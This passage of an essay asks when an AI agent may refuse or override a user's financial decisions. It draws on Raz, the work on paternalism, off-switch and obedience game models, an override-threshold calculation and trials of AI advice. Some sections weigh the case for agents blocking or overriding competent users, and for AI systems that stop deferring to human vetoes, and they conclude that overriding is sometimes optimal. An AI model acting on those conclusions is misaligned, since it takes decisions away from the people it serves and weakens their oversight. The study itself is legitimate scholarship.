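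Excluding them completely would forbid an agent to save the hand of a user who wants to lose it for a £50 bet. One solution is to let a person's will exclude them only within a limited range of decisions. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats the reasons that authorities create in much this way. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that such a reason can defeat even the weightiest considerations within its jurisdiction, but not even the most trivial ones outside it. A user's jurisdiction would easily cover risking their savings on a friend, but it might not cover throwing away a hand for £50. Somebody would still have to draw the boundary, and an agent shouldn't draw it according to how confident it is in its own judgment.

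### Raz's case for deferring to those who know more

Raz also provides the best argument that superior knowledge can create authority. In Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, the question is what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer is known as the service conception, because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its conditions, which in plain words are:

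- **Normal justification.** People do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they let the authority guide them than if they don't.
- **Independence.** On this matter, it is better to get the answer right than to decide for oneself.
- **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to those people.

Placani illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in inflatables but wants the club to run well should follow the rule, and she loses nothing by leaving such decisions to the board. If deciding the question herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on it, however good its judgment.

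This explains why someone might rationally stop second-guessing an AI. Suppose an agent is much better at tax than its user. If the user follows only the instructions that match their own hunches, they lose most of the agent's benefit. Raz thinks they should let the agent's directive replace their own judgment. He also gives consent a much smaller role than Estlund does, allowing it at most to tip the balance in marginal cases.

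Whether an agent may direct a decision depends mostly on the independence condition. The table gives rough answers for some ways a user might use £20,000.

| Decision | Would the user do better by following the agent? | Is getting it right more important than deciding for oneself? |
|---|---|---|
| Which day to sell some shares, to avoid needless tax | Probably, if its record on tax is good | Yes, for almost everyone |
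| Which of two nearly identical savings accounts to use | Yes | Yes |
| How much risk to take with a pension | Perhaps | People will differ |
| Whether to back a friend's restaurant | It may predict the return better, but the return is only part of the question | Probably not |

The theory is hard to apply. Placani points out that people may have no way to compare the value of acting more wisely with the value of deciding for themselves. If following the agent's judgment on the pension would earn the user an extra £3,000, there may be no common scale for judging whether that is worth more or less than having made the decision.

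Kirby also quotes Raz as holding that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". An agent that can't show its user a record they can check would fail this requirement even if its advice were excellent. Kirby thinks Raz is inconsistent about whether people must also believe that the authority is legitimate. If they must, an agent has no authority over a user who hears its objection and doesn't trust it. If they don't have to, the agent could have authority over someone who sincerely and reasonably denied that it did, and Raz could no longer say that obeying the agent was an exercise of the person's own judgement.

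*Authority and Expertise* adds that directives have authority over someone only if that person finds them easier to follow reliably than the reasons themselves. An agent's clear instructions usually meet this condition. But the paper also notes that different people may have reason to follow different experts, in which case no single expert has general authority over all of them. For example, one user might sensibly defer to an agent about tax, while another might sensibly defer to a sister who is a tax lawyer.

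Suppose an agent meets all of Raz's conditions on the day the user tries to sell the shares. The user then ought to do as it says, but that alone doesn't entitle the agent to stop them. Raz's theory is about when a person has a duty to follow a directive, and blocking the sale takes the choice away instead of giving the user a reason. The agent would need a further justification for that, and it is hard to see what it would be for ordinary financial decisions.

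### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

People resent paternalism partly for the low opinion behind it, which Shiffrin and Quong put at the centre of their accounts. An AI that knows its user well may have excellent evidence for that opinion. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, endorse David Enoch's reply to such accounts, which is that if someone is a bad decision-maker, we ought to believe that they are. On this view, any wrong lies in acting on the belief and infringing their autonomy.

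Some philosophers think that a belief alone can wrong the person it is about. Bengtson and Midtgaard answer that such a belief still doesn't violate the person's autonomy, since the person remains free to do whatever they were going to do. So an agent may conclude from eleven failed investments that its user is a poor judge of businesses, and may use that conclusion to decide which facts to mention. It would be odd to require the agent to ignore those failures out of respect for the user.

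Enoch also separates two things people mean by autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last say, and non-alienation, which is living by one's own values and deep commitments. In his example, he asks his daughter for the salt at dinner and explains that he knows the health risks, but she still won't pass it. She denies him the last say over his own body, but she hardly threatens his deepest commitments.

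Superior knowledge helps only with non-alienation. An agent that knew a user's deepest values could block an impulsive payment and bring the user's life closer to those values, but it would still take the final say away from the user. Although Enoch thinks non-alienation is the more basic value, which might seem to favour the agent, he argues that in politics the state should treat people's choices as conclusive evidence of their commitments. His reasons are that looking any deeper is not the state's business and that people should be treated as responsible for what they choose.

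An AI agent resembles both the daughter and the state. It is present in its user's private life, as a daughter is, but an organisation the user has never met designed it and can change it for everyone. Most people would not want such an organisation to examine their deep commitments before releasing their money, which is a good reason to give sovereignty the same priority here as in politics.

### Does knowing someone closely make a difference?

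Many people would accept interference from a spouse that they wouldn't accept from a stranger. Enoch mentions a wife who hides candy from her husband to protect him from his weak will. If we accept this because spouses know each other well, an assistant that has talked to someone every day for five years might have earned some of the same latitude.

Bengtson and Midtgaard argue that paternalism is no less wrong between intimates than between strangers. They grant that knowing a person well makes an intervention more likely to benefit them, and that this affects whether it is justified. But a therapist may know more about us than our friends do, and so might a stranger with "a highly effective algorithm". We don't usually think that the stranger may therefore run our lives. They also cite experiments in which people showed less loss aversion when choosing for others than for themselves, so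 an outsider may sometimes judge more clearly.

This argument does more to show that intimacy isn't the source of the permission than to show that knowledge doesn't matter. The paper concedes that knowledge matters to some extent, and the case of the stranger with the algorithm most needs its own argument.

In Bengtson and Midtgaard's example, a woman keeps falling for unsuitable men and talks about it openly with a friend. The friend intercepts a message from a man she thinks will break the woman's heart. The friend may be right about him, and everything that makes her right may have come from the woman herself, but Bengtson and Midtgaard think the woman could still reply that it is her love life, messed up as it is. She confided in her friend to get support. Things would be different if she had said, "I wish you would stop me before I got too deep into such relationships." Even that might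 not settle whether the friend may intervene, but it would be closer to consent than the friend's knowledge is.

A user who tells an agent about their gambling at two in the morning is in a similar position. If the agent later uses the confession to block a payment, the user may feel that it has used their openness against them and stop confiding in it. The agent would then know less the next time it had good reason to warn them.

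### What is different about a machine

An AI can often explain what it knows, so its knowledge gives it less reason to override the user. If it notices that the friend's accounts leave out the rent, it can tell the user. It can't do this in an emergency that leaves no time to explain, or when it can't give reasons for a prediction. If it can say only that the deal resembles others that ended badly, it can still report how often such predictions have been right, and the user can take that into account. If it has no track record to give, the user can't tell whether it knows better, and Raz's requirement that authority be knowable counts against letting it decide.

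Interference may also be less insulting from a machine than from a person. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that paternalism by the state doesn't deny anyone's equal standing, because a state isn't the kind of thing that can be someone's equal or superior. General laws also carry less stigma because they don't single anyone out. Turner is writing about governments, but software isn't a fellow citizen claiming a higher rank either. A user might find it less humiliating to have a payment blocked by an AI agent than by a relative.

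The comparison with laws has limits. Turner thinks distance helps because laws ignore the details of individual lives, but a personal agent acts on those details. Turner also warns that policymakers may hold the public in contempt, and the people who write an AI's rules could do the same. An act can also be insulting even if nobody means it to be, as Cholbi's account implies. Bengtson and Midtgaard discuss a man who tries to get his partner to work less purely for her health, but whose interference may suggest that women shouldn't spend so long away from home. An agent that questioned women's investments more often than men's could have a similar meaning, whatever caused the pattern. Even when there is no insult, the agent has taken a decision that belonged to the user.

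Scale is a clearer reason not to let an AI decide. *Positive Alignment* reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Suppose a million users each ask a different human adviser about an investment, and each adviser is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. About 100,000 users will get bad advice, and that number will hardly vary. If the million users instead ask the same AI, which is also wrong one time in ten but makes the same mistake with everyone, there is a one in ten chance that they all get bad advice; otherwise none of them do. The average is the same, but one bad assumption could make a million people lose out together. Real advisers follow some of the same fashions, and a real model's answers vary with the conversation, so actual cases fall somewhere between these extremes.

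Mistakes that all agents share are also harder to discover. When only some friends talk people out of investing in restaurants, others still invest, and everyone can eventually see which restaurants survive. If every agent blocked such investments, there would be fewer restaurants to learn from, and the agents' pessimism might seem correct even if it was wrong. Letting users ignore the advice helps expose the unknown biases that Sunstein warns about, because some users will ignore it and turn out to be right.

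The company behind the agent has interests too. Mill argued partly from motive, on the grounds that nobody cares about a person's well-being as much as that person does, and an AI doesn't care more just because it knows more. Bengtson and Midtgaard quote Raz as holding that purely paternalistic coercion is normally justified only from people "whose good intentions are beyond doubt". Few companies could meet that standard. Raz's dependence condition also excludes directives meant to avoid complaints or lawsuits, because they don't rest on the user's reasons. It would be useful to compare how often an agent objects when doing so costs the company money and when it makes the company money. If an agent blocks transfers to a rival bank but never questions its own subscription fee, its developer should explain why.

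### Who may say what is good for the user?

All of this assumes there is something for the agent to know better. That is clear enough in the tax case, where the user wants to pay less and the agent knows how. It is much less clear in the restaurant case, because before the agent can say that investing is a mistake, someone has to decide whether the user's loyalty to a friend is a value or a bias.

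The Cosmos Institute thinks choice engines quietly take over at this point. An engine that steers people towards what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased has to classify each departure from that choice as a preference or an error, so it sets the standard it judges them by. Users may feel that they are becoming more rational. After enough recommendations, what they want may match what the engine recommends, and nobody will be able to tell whether the user or the engine changed. This is speculative, but it shows that an agent can partly create the basis for its own claim to know better.

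Several parties might claim the right to set the standard. A company can consult psychologists about what makes lives go well. But findings about people in general are little help in deciding how this user should weigh security against friendship, and a company's view of the good life gives it no more right to rule than the Catholics have in Estlund's example. A community may have a better claim if its members chose to belong to it. *Positive Alignment*, whose writers include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, would let both individuals and communities decide what an AI should aim at. But that doesn't mean a community may decide for a member who disagrees. If a church configured an agent to discourage its members from leaving, a member who wanted to leave would need the agent to act on their wishes rather than the church's.

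*Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. Under consented guidance, the system's expertise is still useful, but the user decides which goals it serves. The paper also allows that some people will want a system that just follows instructions.

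If the restaurant investor likes to keep six months' rent in the bank, the agent can work out that sending £20,000 would leave them with only four, and it should tell them. The investor should then decide whether four months' rent is enough when a friend needs the money.

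## Would overriding do better than obeying? The calculation

An agent may be correct that its user would be better off if it took over a decision, even if it has no right to do so. Computer scientists have used mathematical models to study how often the agent is likely to be correct, and recent trials have measured whether people benefit from following an AI's advice.

### Should robots be obedient?

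Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, were the first to formalise the trade-off between how often a robot obeys and how much good it does. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can carry out each order or do something else, and its only aim is to do what is best for the person. Every action has features, such as how much money it makes and how risky it is, and the person gives each feature a certain weight. The value of an action to the person is

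R = θ · φ

where φ lists the action's features and θ lists the weights. To get R, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders.

The person also makes mistakes. The chance that they order a particular action is proportional to exp(R/β), so they usually choose well when one option is much better and less well when the options are close. They make more mistakes when β is larger. With β = 2, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one about 88% of the time if it is worth 4 points more, but only about 62% of the time if it is worth 1 point more.

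Milli and colleagues compare robots by two quantities. Obedience, O, is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is how much more the person gets, on average, from the robot's action than they would have got from the action they ordered. The main results are:

1. If Δ > 0, then O < 1. A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders.
2. The best possible robot acts on E[θ | h], its average estimate of the weights given the history h of orders. For this robot, Δ ≥ 0 in every round.
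3. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational.
4. If the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the truth, Δ approaches the largest value it could have, and O approaches the probability that the person's order was the best one.

The second result follows because obeying is always one of the robot's options. A robot that picks the option with the highest expected value therefore can't do worse on average than one that obeys, as long as its beliefs about the person are sound.

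The robot in this model does better than obeying only by comparing many orders, because it knows nothing about the world that the person doesn't. If a user has picked the cheaper of two similar flights nineteen times and orders the more expensive one on the twentieth, the last order was probably a mistake. A more careless person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are worse evidence of it.

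How the robot estimates the weights also matters. A simple method is to pick the weights that make the person's orders most likely. A robot using this method obeys the person's first order if any weights could make that order the best one, and no other robot that infers weights is more obedient at that stage. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it also behaves the same way if it misjudges how careless the person is. A developer might reasonably choose the simpler method for these reasons, even though it does slightly worse when every assumption is correct.

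### A robot whose model leaves something out

These results assume that the robot's list of features includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose lists left out some of those features. These robots disobeyed more often than they should have, and Δ could fall below zero, which means the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

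Suppose an agent's model of the restaurant investor includes return and risk but not friendship. The investment looks bad on both counts, so the agent can explain the order only as a mistake or a wish to lose money, and a mistake is more plausible. Better data about restaurants would only make the agent more confident that the user is mistaken, because the data would confirm that the investment has a low return and a high risk.

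The user's orders sometimes reveal a gap in the agent's model. Suppose the user can put £0, £10,000 or £20,000 into the restaurant, and the agent counts only expected return. Someone who cared only about return would put in everything or nothing, so £10,000 is never the single best choice, whatever weight the agent gives to return. A user who orders it once may have made a mistake, but if they keep giving orders like this, the agent's model is probably missing something.

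Milli and colleagues turn this idea into a test:

1. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order. They used the first ten.
2. For each of these orders, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone, and checks whether acting on the estimate would have led it to do what the person ordered.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, the robot starts acting on its own estimates. If not, it goes on obeying.

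The test relies on the simple method's tendency to obey a first order. With the right features, mismatches should be rare, so frequent mismatches suggest that features are missing. In the simulations, a robot with the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test would require the agent to obey the first ten orders even if one of them was disastrous. And it can detect a missing value only if that value affects those early orders. If a user spends the first month asking the agent to pay bills, it can't discover that its model leaves out friendship. By the time the restaurant comes up, the agent will have passed the test and stopped automatically obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

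### Asking first: the off-switch game

An agent can also propose an override and let the user veto it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows what U is, and the robot doesn't. If the human vetoes exactly those actions that would be bad for them, proposing beats the better of the robot's other two options by

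min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The expected gain from asking the human first is the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from approving a good action and the expected loss avoided by vetoing a bad one. It is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a very confident robot should therefore ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this conclusion depends on the human being reasonably rational, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

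*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that much smaller failures are enough to stop an AI from asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, while asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because Alice will veto the booking if it would be bad for her.

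Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, though the gain is small. If there is a probability ε that Alice gives the wrong answer, perhaps because she is deceiving herself about what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob then does better by booking without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. In the original version, ε had to be above about 31%.

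The more confident an AI is, the fewer mistakes a user has to make before the AI stops consulting them. That might be fine if the confidence were justified, but Neth points out that the confidence depends on the AI's prior, meaning what it believed about the user before they said anything. Getting the prior right, he adds, is presumably as hard as writing down human values correctly, which is the task the off-switch game was meant to avoid.

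In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the game to people with limited rationality. They prove that an AI will stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also show that some apparent irrationality comes from the way developers collect data. Developers usually make people say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare them. A person who can't compare them may pick one answer on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the AI will treat the reversal as an error. Similarly, the restaurant investor may be unable to rank a friendship against a secure old age. If an AI mistakes their wavering for poor judgement, it will trust them less than it should.

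### When one side knows more

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Most real agents know things their users don't, such as the name on the receiving account. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side have private information and find that an AI should sometimes act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

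In the paper's example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows whether it has code for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

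If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. It rises because old code can do little harm, and asking about it would lead the person to veto it in cases where it would have worked.

But the AI could tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. An agent that can tell its user all it knows about a transfer therefore doesn't need to override a rational user. Likewise, a user who could tell the agent everything would lose nothing by letting it decide. The calculation favours neither arrangement, but the user's authority over their own money is a reason to let the user decide.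 It is also much easier for an agent to report a mismatched account name than for a user to write down everything they care about. Partial communication, however, can sometimes mean that the AI defers less under the best policy.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The dog gets +1 for blocking a harmful command, and −1 for blocking a harmless one or obeying a harmful one. It gets nothing for reaching the destination. If a safe route exists, the handler reaches the destination when both play optimally. But the game can also contain "safety traps", in which the handler never gets hurt and never arrives, while the dog keeps earning points for blocking harmful commands. A developer who scored a financial agent by the number of losses it prevented could create a similar trap. The user's savings would stay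 in a low-interest account for thirty years, and each blocked investment would count as a success. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the dog always knows which commands are harmful, which no agent does.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the problem of missing features by not trying to infer what people want. Their AI instead tries to preserve people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They measure one person's power as

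I = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the person's chance of achieving a particular goal, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. (The exponent can vary, but they suggest 2.) A person who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If spending £20,000 leaves only two of those goals achievable, they are down to 1 bit.

Such an agent can't mistake loyalty for an error, because it makes no guess about the user's motives. But it also can't distinguish backing a friend from wasting the money, since both use up options. People save money partly so they can eventually give up some options for something they want more. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow orders and to avoid irreversible changes, but the restaurant investor is ordering one.

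### A threshold for overriding

A developer who wants a rule can start from a simple calculation. It needs four quantities, with the last three on the same scale:

- p is the probability that the user is mistaken.
- B is the benefit of overriding a user who is mistaken.
- L is the loss from overriding a user who is right.
- C is the cost of taking the decision away from the user, whether they are right or wrong.

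Overriding is then worth pB − (1 − p)L − C, compared with zero for obeying. Setting this above zero and solving for p gives the rule to override only if

p > (L + C) / (B + L)

If B = 10, L = 5 and C = 2, the threshold is 7/15, or about 0.47. At p = 0.8, overriding is worth 8 − 1 − 2 = 5.

That only shows that overriding is better than obeying silently. Suppose a warning persuades 70% of mistaken users, and the time and irritation it involves count as a loss of 0.5. At p = 0.8, the warning is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.1, slightly more than the override. The agent could also warn everyone and then override those who insist.

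| Probability that the user is mistaken | Override | Warn, then obey | Warn, then override anyone who insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.50 | 1.60 | −2.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.62 |
| 95% | 7.25 | 6.15 | 8.08 |

If the AI can warn the user first, overriding is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.74 before the warning, rather than 0.47. Many mistaken users change their minds when warned, so those who still insist are more likely to be right. At p = 0.8, a user who insists after the warning has a 55% chance of being mistaken.

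On these numbers the agent should still override that user, so the calculation alone doesn't protect the user's last word. But the table assigns the same 2-point penalty to overriding someone who has heard the objection and rejected it as to overriding someone who hasn't. Many people would object more to overriding the first person. If the penalty for overriding that person is above about 3.2 points, the agent should obey.

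The warning's narrow advantage at 80% also depends on invented figures, and small changes to them would reverse it. Overriding would do better if the warning persuaded only 68% of mistaken users, or if it led more than a tenth of correct users to abandon a good decision.

The formula is more useful for explaining why short holds are easier to justify than refusals. If an agent holds a suspicious payment for an hour while the user rings the bank, L and C might each be 0.1, and B might be 20. The threshold is then about 1%. L and C are much higher for a permanent refusal, so it needs much stronger evidence.

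An agent can also easily enter the wrong probability. Here, p is the probability that the user is making a mistake by investing in the friend's restaurant. Even if the agent is 80% sure that the restaurant will fail, p could be close to zero if the user expects to lose the money and wants to help anyway.

### When the agent and the user disagree

A developer might set p by looking at how accurate the agent is overall. This overstates the case for overriding, because the agent considers an override only when the user disagrees with it. Suppose each decision has two options. The agent picks the right one 95% of the time and the user 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, we would expect the following:

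| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | 855 | 95 |
| **Agent wrong** | 45 | 5 |

The agent and the user disagree in 95 + 45 = 140 cases, or 14%. The agent is wrong in 45 of these, so the user is mistaken in about 68% of disagreements, not 95%. With the values above, overriding is therefore better than silent obedience, but a warning followed by obedience is better still. The detector of incompetent users had a similar weakness, since its overall accuracy was a poor guide to how often its flags were correct.

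If the agent overrode the user in every disagreement, 950 decisions would be right instead of 900. Those 50 extra correct decisions would take 140 overrides, or nearly three each.

The result is sensitive to the user's accuracy. If the user is right 97% of the time, perhaps because the decision is about what they value, the agent is wrong in 63% of disagreements, even though it is right 95% of the time overall. That 95% is generous for such decisions, since predictors of patients' choices were much less accurate.

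Independent errors are close to the worst case for the agent in this example. If the same facts mislead both the agent and the user, they will often be wrong together, and the agent will be right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements. But an overall accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. An agent whose model leaves out friendship may be right about nearly every bill and booking yet wrong in most cases where a user puts a friend first, and those are the cases where it will disagree with the user.

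### Can autonomy have a price?

C is supposed to represent what is lost when an agent takes a decision away from someone, but any finite C can be outweighed. With p = 0.8, L = 5 and C = 1,000, the formula would still permit an override if B were above about 1,250. Someone who thinks a competent adult's choice can never be outweighed in this way will reject the formula, however high the developer sets C.

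One response is to rank respect for the choice above welfare instead of giving it a number. The agent first rules out every action that overrides a competent choice, then compares the rest by how much good they do. Economists call this a lexical ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Benavoli and colleagues use such an ordering to rank shutdown commands above the AI's task, so no amount of progress on the task can justify evading a command to shut down.

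A lexical rule has trouble with uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a sleepless user can't make the decision tonight. There is still a 1% chance that it would be overriding a competent choice, and if avoiding that has absolute priority, the agent may never act. An absolutist could answer that the agent should first decide whether the user is competent, by some reasonable standard of evidence, and then apply the rule. This seems right, but to set that standard, the absolutist still has to weigh the risk of overriding a competent user against the risk of obeying an incompetent one.

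Even a lexical rule wouldn't meet Groll's objection, because it still counts a competent user's welfare among the agent's reasons, only lower down.

People who reject a finite C can still use the formula to help an agent decide whether a warning is worth the interruption, or what to do for a user who can't decide for themselves.

### Does AI advice make people better off?

B has the least evidence behind it. No one can observe what would have happened if a user had taken the other path, and developers rarely follow users long enough to learn what happened on the path they took. Anderson and colleagues add that feedback becomes scarcer and noisier the longer it takes to arrive. Trials of AI advice come closest to measuring B.

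*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, is the most informative study. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had a safety-oriented prompt, whether it gave specific steps to take, and whether it had the person's details. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

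By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobbies group, which also received some suggestions. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very serious still followed the advice.

It didn't make them feel better than the hobbies group. Immediately after the conversation, the change in their score on a combined measure of well-being was 0.09 points worse than the controls'. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice did report greater improvements than people who didn't, but so did those who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are both more likely to take advice and more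 likely to feel better.

Bad advice doesn't seem to explain the result. A filter flagged and replaced potentially harmful messages, and without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. Rates of worsening depression and anxiety were also about the same in every group.

This is strong evidence that people readily take an AI's advice, but weaker evidence that the advice is useless. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how they would have done without a conversation. The participants also reported their own behaviour. A general well-being score may miss what matters about a decision. Someone who avoided losing £20,000 might feel no happier three weeks later than someone who never had the money at risk. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so current models may give better advice.

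Still, the trial gives developers reason to doubt that B is large just because an agent's advice sounds sensible. If three-quarters of people do what an AI suggests, a warning will often be enough to stop a mistaken user without an override. But it will also stop some users who were right, a number set to zero in the table above.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives a possible example. In a ten-day trial, run first with students and then with a national online sample, some people reflected on their future by talking to a GPT-4o agent and others by writing in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. This could be an improvement if the plans were poor, or a harm if the agent unsettled people who had chosen well, and we can't determine which from the measure of commitment.

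Other trials suggest that the effects depend on how long people use an AI and what it is for. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that brief conversations with a chatbot raised people's happiness at that moment more than journaling did. But in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people assigned to a month of emotional conversations ended with relatively worse emotional health, although a single conversation had made no difference. The best results came from an app built to improve well-being, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested on US college students for six weeks. It found more positive feelings and a steeper fall in loneliness. The app's chatbot leads people into short exercises based on well-being research, so this result is weak evidence about an agent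 that gives opinions on its user's decisions.

Users' ratings are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth used no AI. People with the agreeable AI found the conversations more helpful and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives at the end than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and no more willing to consider that they might be wrong. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one. A developer who estimated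 B from users' ratings would conclude that the agreeable AI was good for them.

Knowing more about the user may not help an agent give better advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people whose AI had their personal details were slightly better off at the follow-up than people whose AI didn't, but no better off than the hobbies group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. The AI remembered earlier conversations for some, had answers to a long questionnaire for others, and had no personal information for the rest. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't show whether the advice improved anyone's relationships, but it suggests that users may come to trust an agent simply because they have talked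 to it for a while.

Help may also do more good when people choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Emotional support was better only when people had chosen it, and the conversations shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't. If the same is true of practical decisions, an agent that imposes its judgement can't assume it will do as much good as one whose user asked for its judgement.

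None of these trials let an AI override anyone. A company could run one ethically with volunteers who wanted protection from their own late-night transfers. It could randomly assign half of them to an agent that warns and half to an agent that also holds the money until morning. A year later, it could compare the two groups' bank balances and complaints.

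## Refusing with reasons and leaving the user the last word

An agent that refuses to send the £20,000 will sometimes be wrong, and the user is usually best placed to show it. They can do so only if the agent explains its refusal and is prepared to give way.

### Four checks and a reason

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask how engineers should build machines that disobey. Building a machine that ignores people is easy, but building one that disobeys responsibly is harder, because it must identify which commands to question, justify its refusals, and allow for the possibility that it is mistaken.

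A machine that does stop to think runs through four checks in order. For the savings agent they might look like this:

1. Is the request feasible? The account may not hold £20,000.
2. Is it safe? The payee may be a fraudster.
3. Does it break a law or a moral or social norm? The user may be hiding money from a court.
4. Is it efficient? The agent may be halfway through a tax return that is due at midnight.

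The feasibility check comes first because there is no point in debating whether a payment is wise if it can't go through. Keeping this check separate from the others also helps keep the agent honest. If the agent thinks a payment is unwise and falsely tells the user that the bank's systems are down, it presents a safety refusal as a feasibility refusal.

Slavkovik and colleagues want a different kind of reason for each kind of refusal. If the task turned out to be impossible, the machine should say what it tried and what happened. If it refuses for safety, it should give a safety analysis. If it refuses on moral or legal grounds, it should name the norm and explain why it exists, and if it refuses for efficiency, it should say which other responsibilities came first.

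They also distinguish an explanation, which tells the user how the machine reached its decision, from a justification, which also has to show why it couldn't have decided otherwise. "This payment looks risky" is barely an explanation. "The account belongs to a private individual, your bank never asks customers to move money to one, and I can't get it back once it has gone" comes much closer to a justification, and it contains three claims the user can check. If the user says that the individual is their solicitor, the agent has to think again. In the scheme Slavkovik and colleagues propose, a user's objection starts a new round of deliberation. That is better than a bare "confirm" button, which gives the agent no new information.

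Running these checks on every command would make the agent unbearable, so something has to trigger them. The simplest trigger is a fixed list, such as all transfers above £5,000 to new payees. This makes refusals easy to explain, but the list will miss whatever its author didn't think of. A more flexible agent could start checking when a command crosses some threshold, such as interrupting another task. Or it could examine commands at random for a while and learn which contexts, tasks and users tend to cause trouble. One of the paper's examples of a fixed list is a machine that refuses all requests from a person named Michael. A developer is unlikely to write that rule, but an agent that learned its own triggers could adopt a similar one, such as questioning everyone over 70, and it might be a long time before anyone noticed.

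### Which refusals the user may overturn

Slavkovik and colleagues then set out which refusals a user may overturn. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Ground for refusing | May the user insist? | An example with the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The account holds only £12,000 |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | The friend's restaurant will probably fail |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | The money is for a gas boiler that could poison the neighbours |
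| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | The payment site may infect the agent with malware |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The payment breaks the rules of a savings scheme |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | The agent is busy with the tax return |

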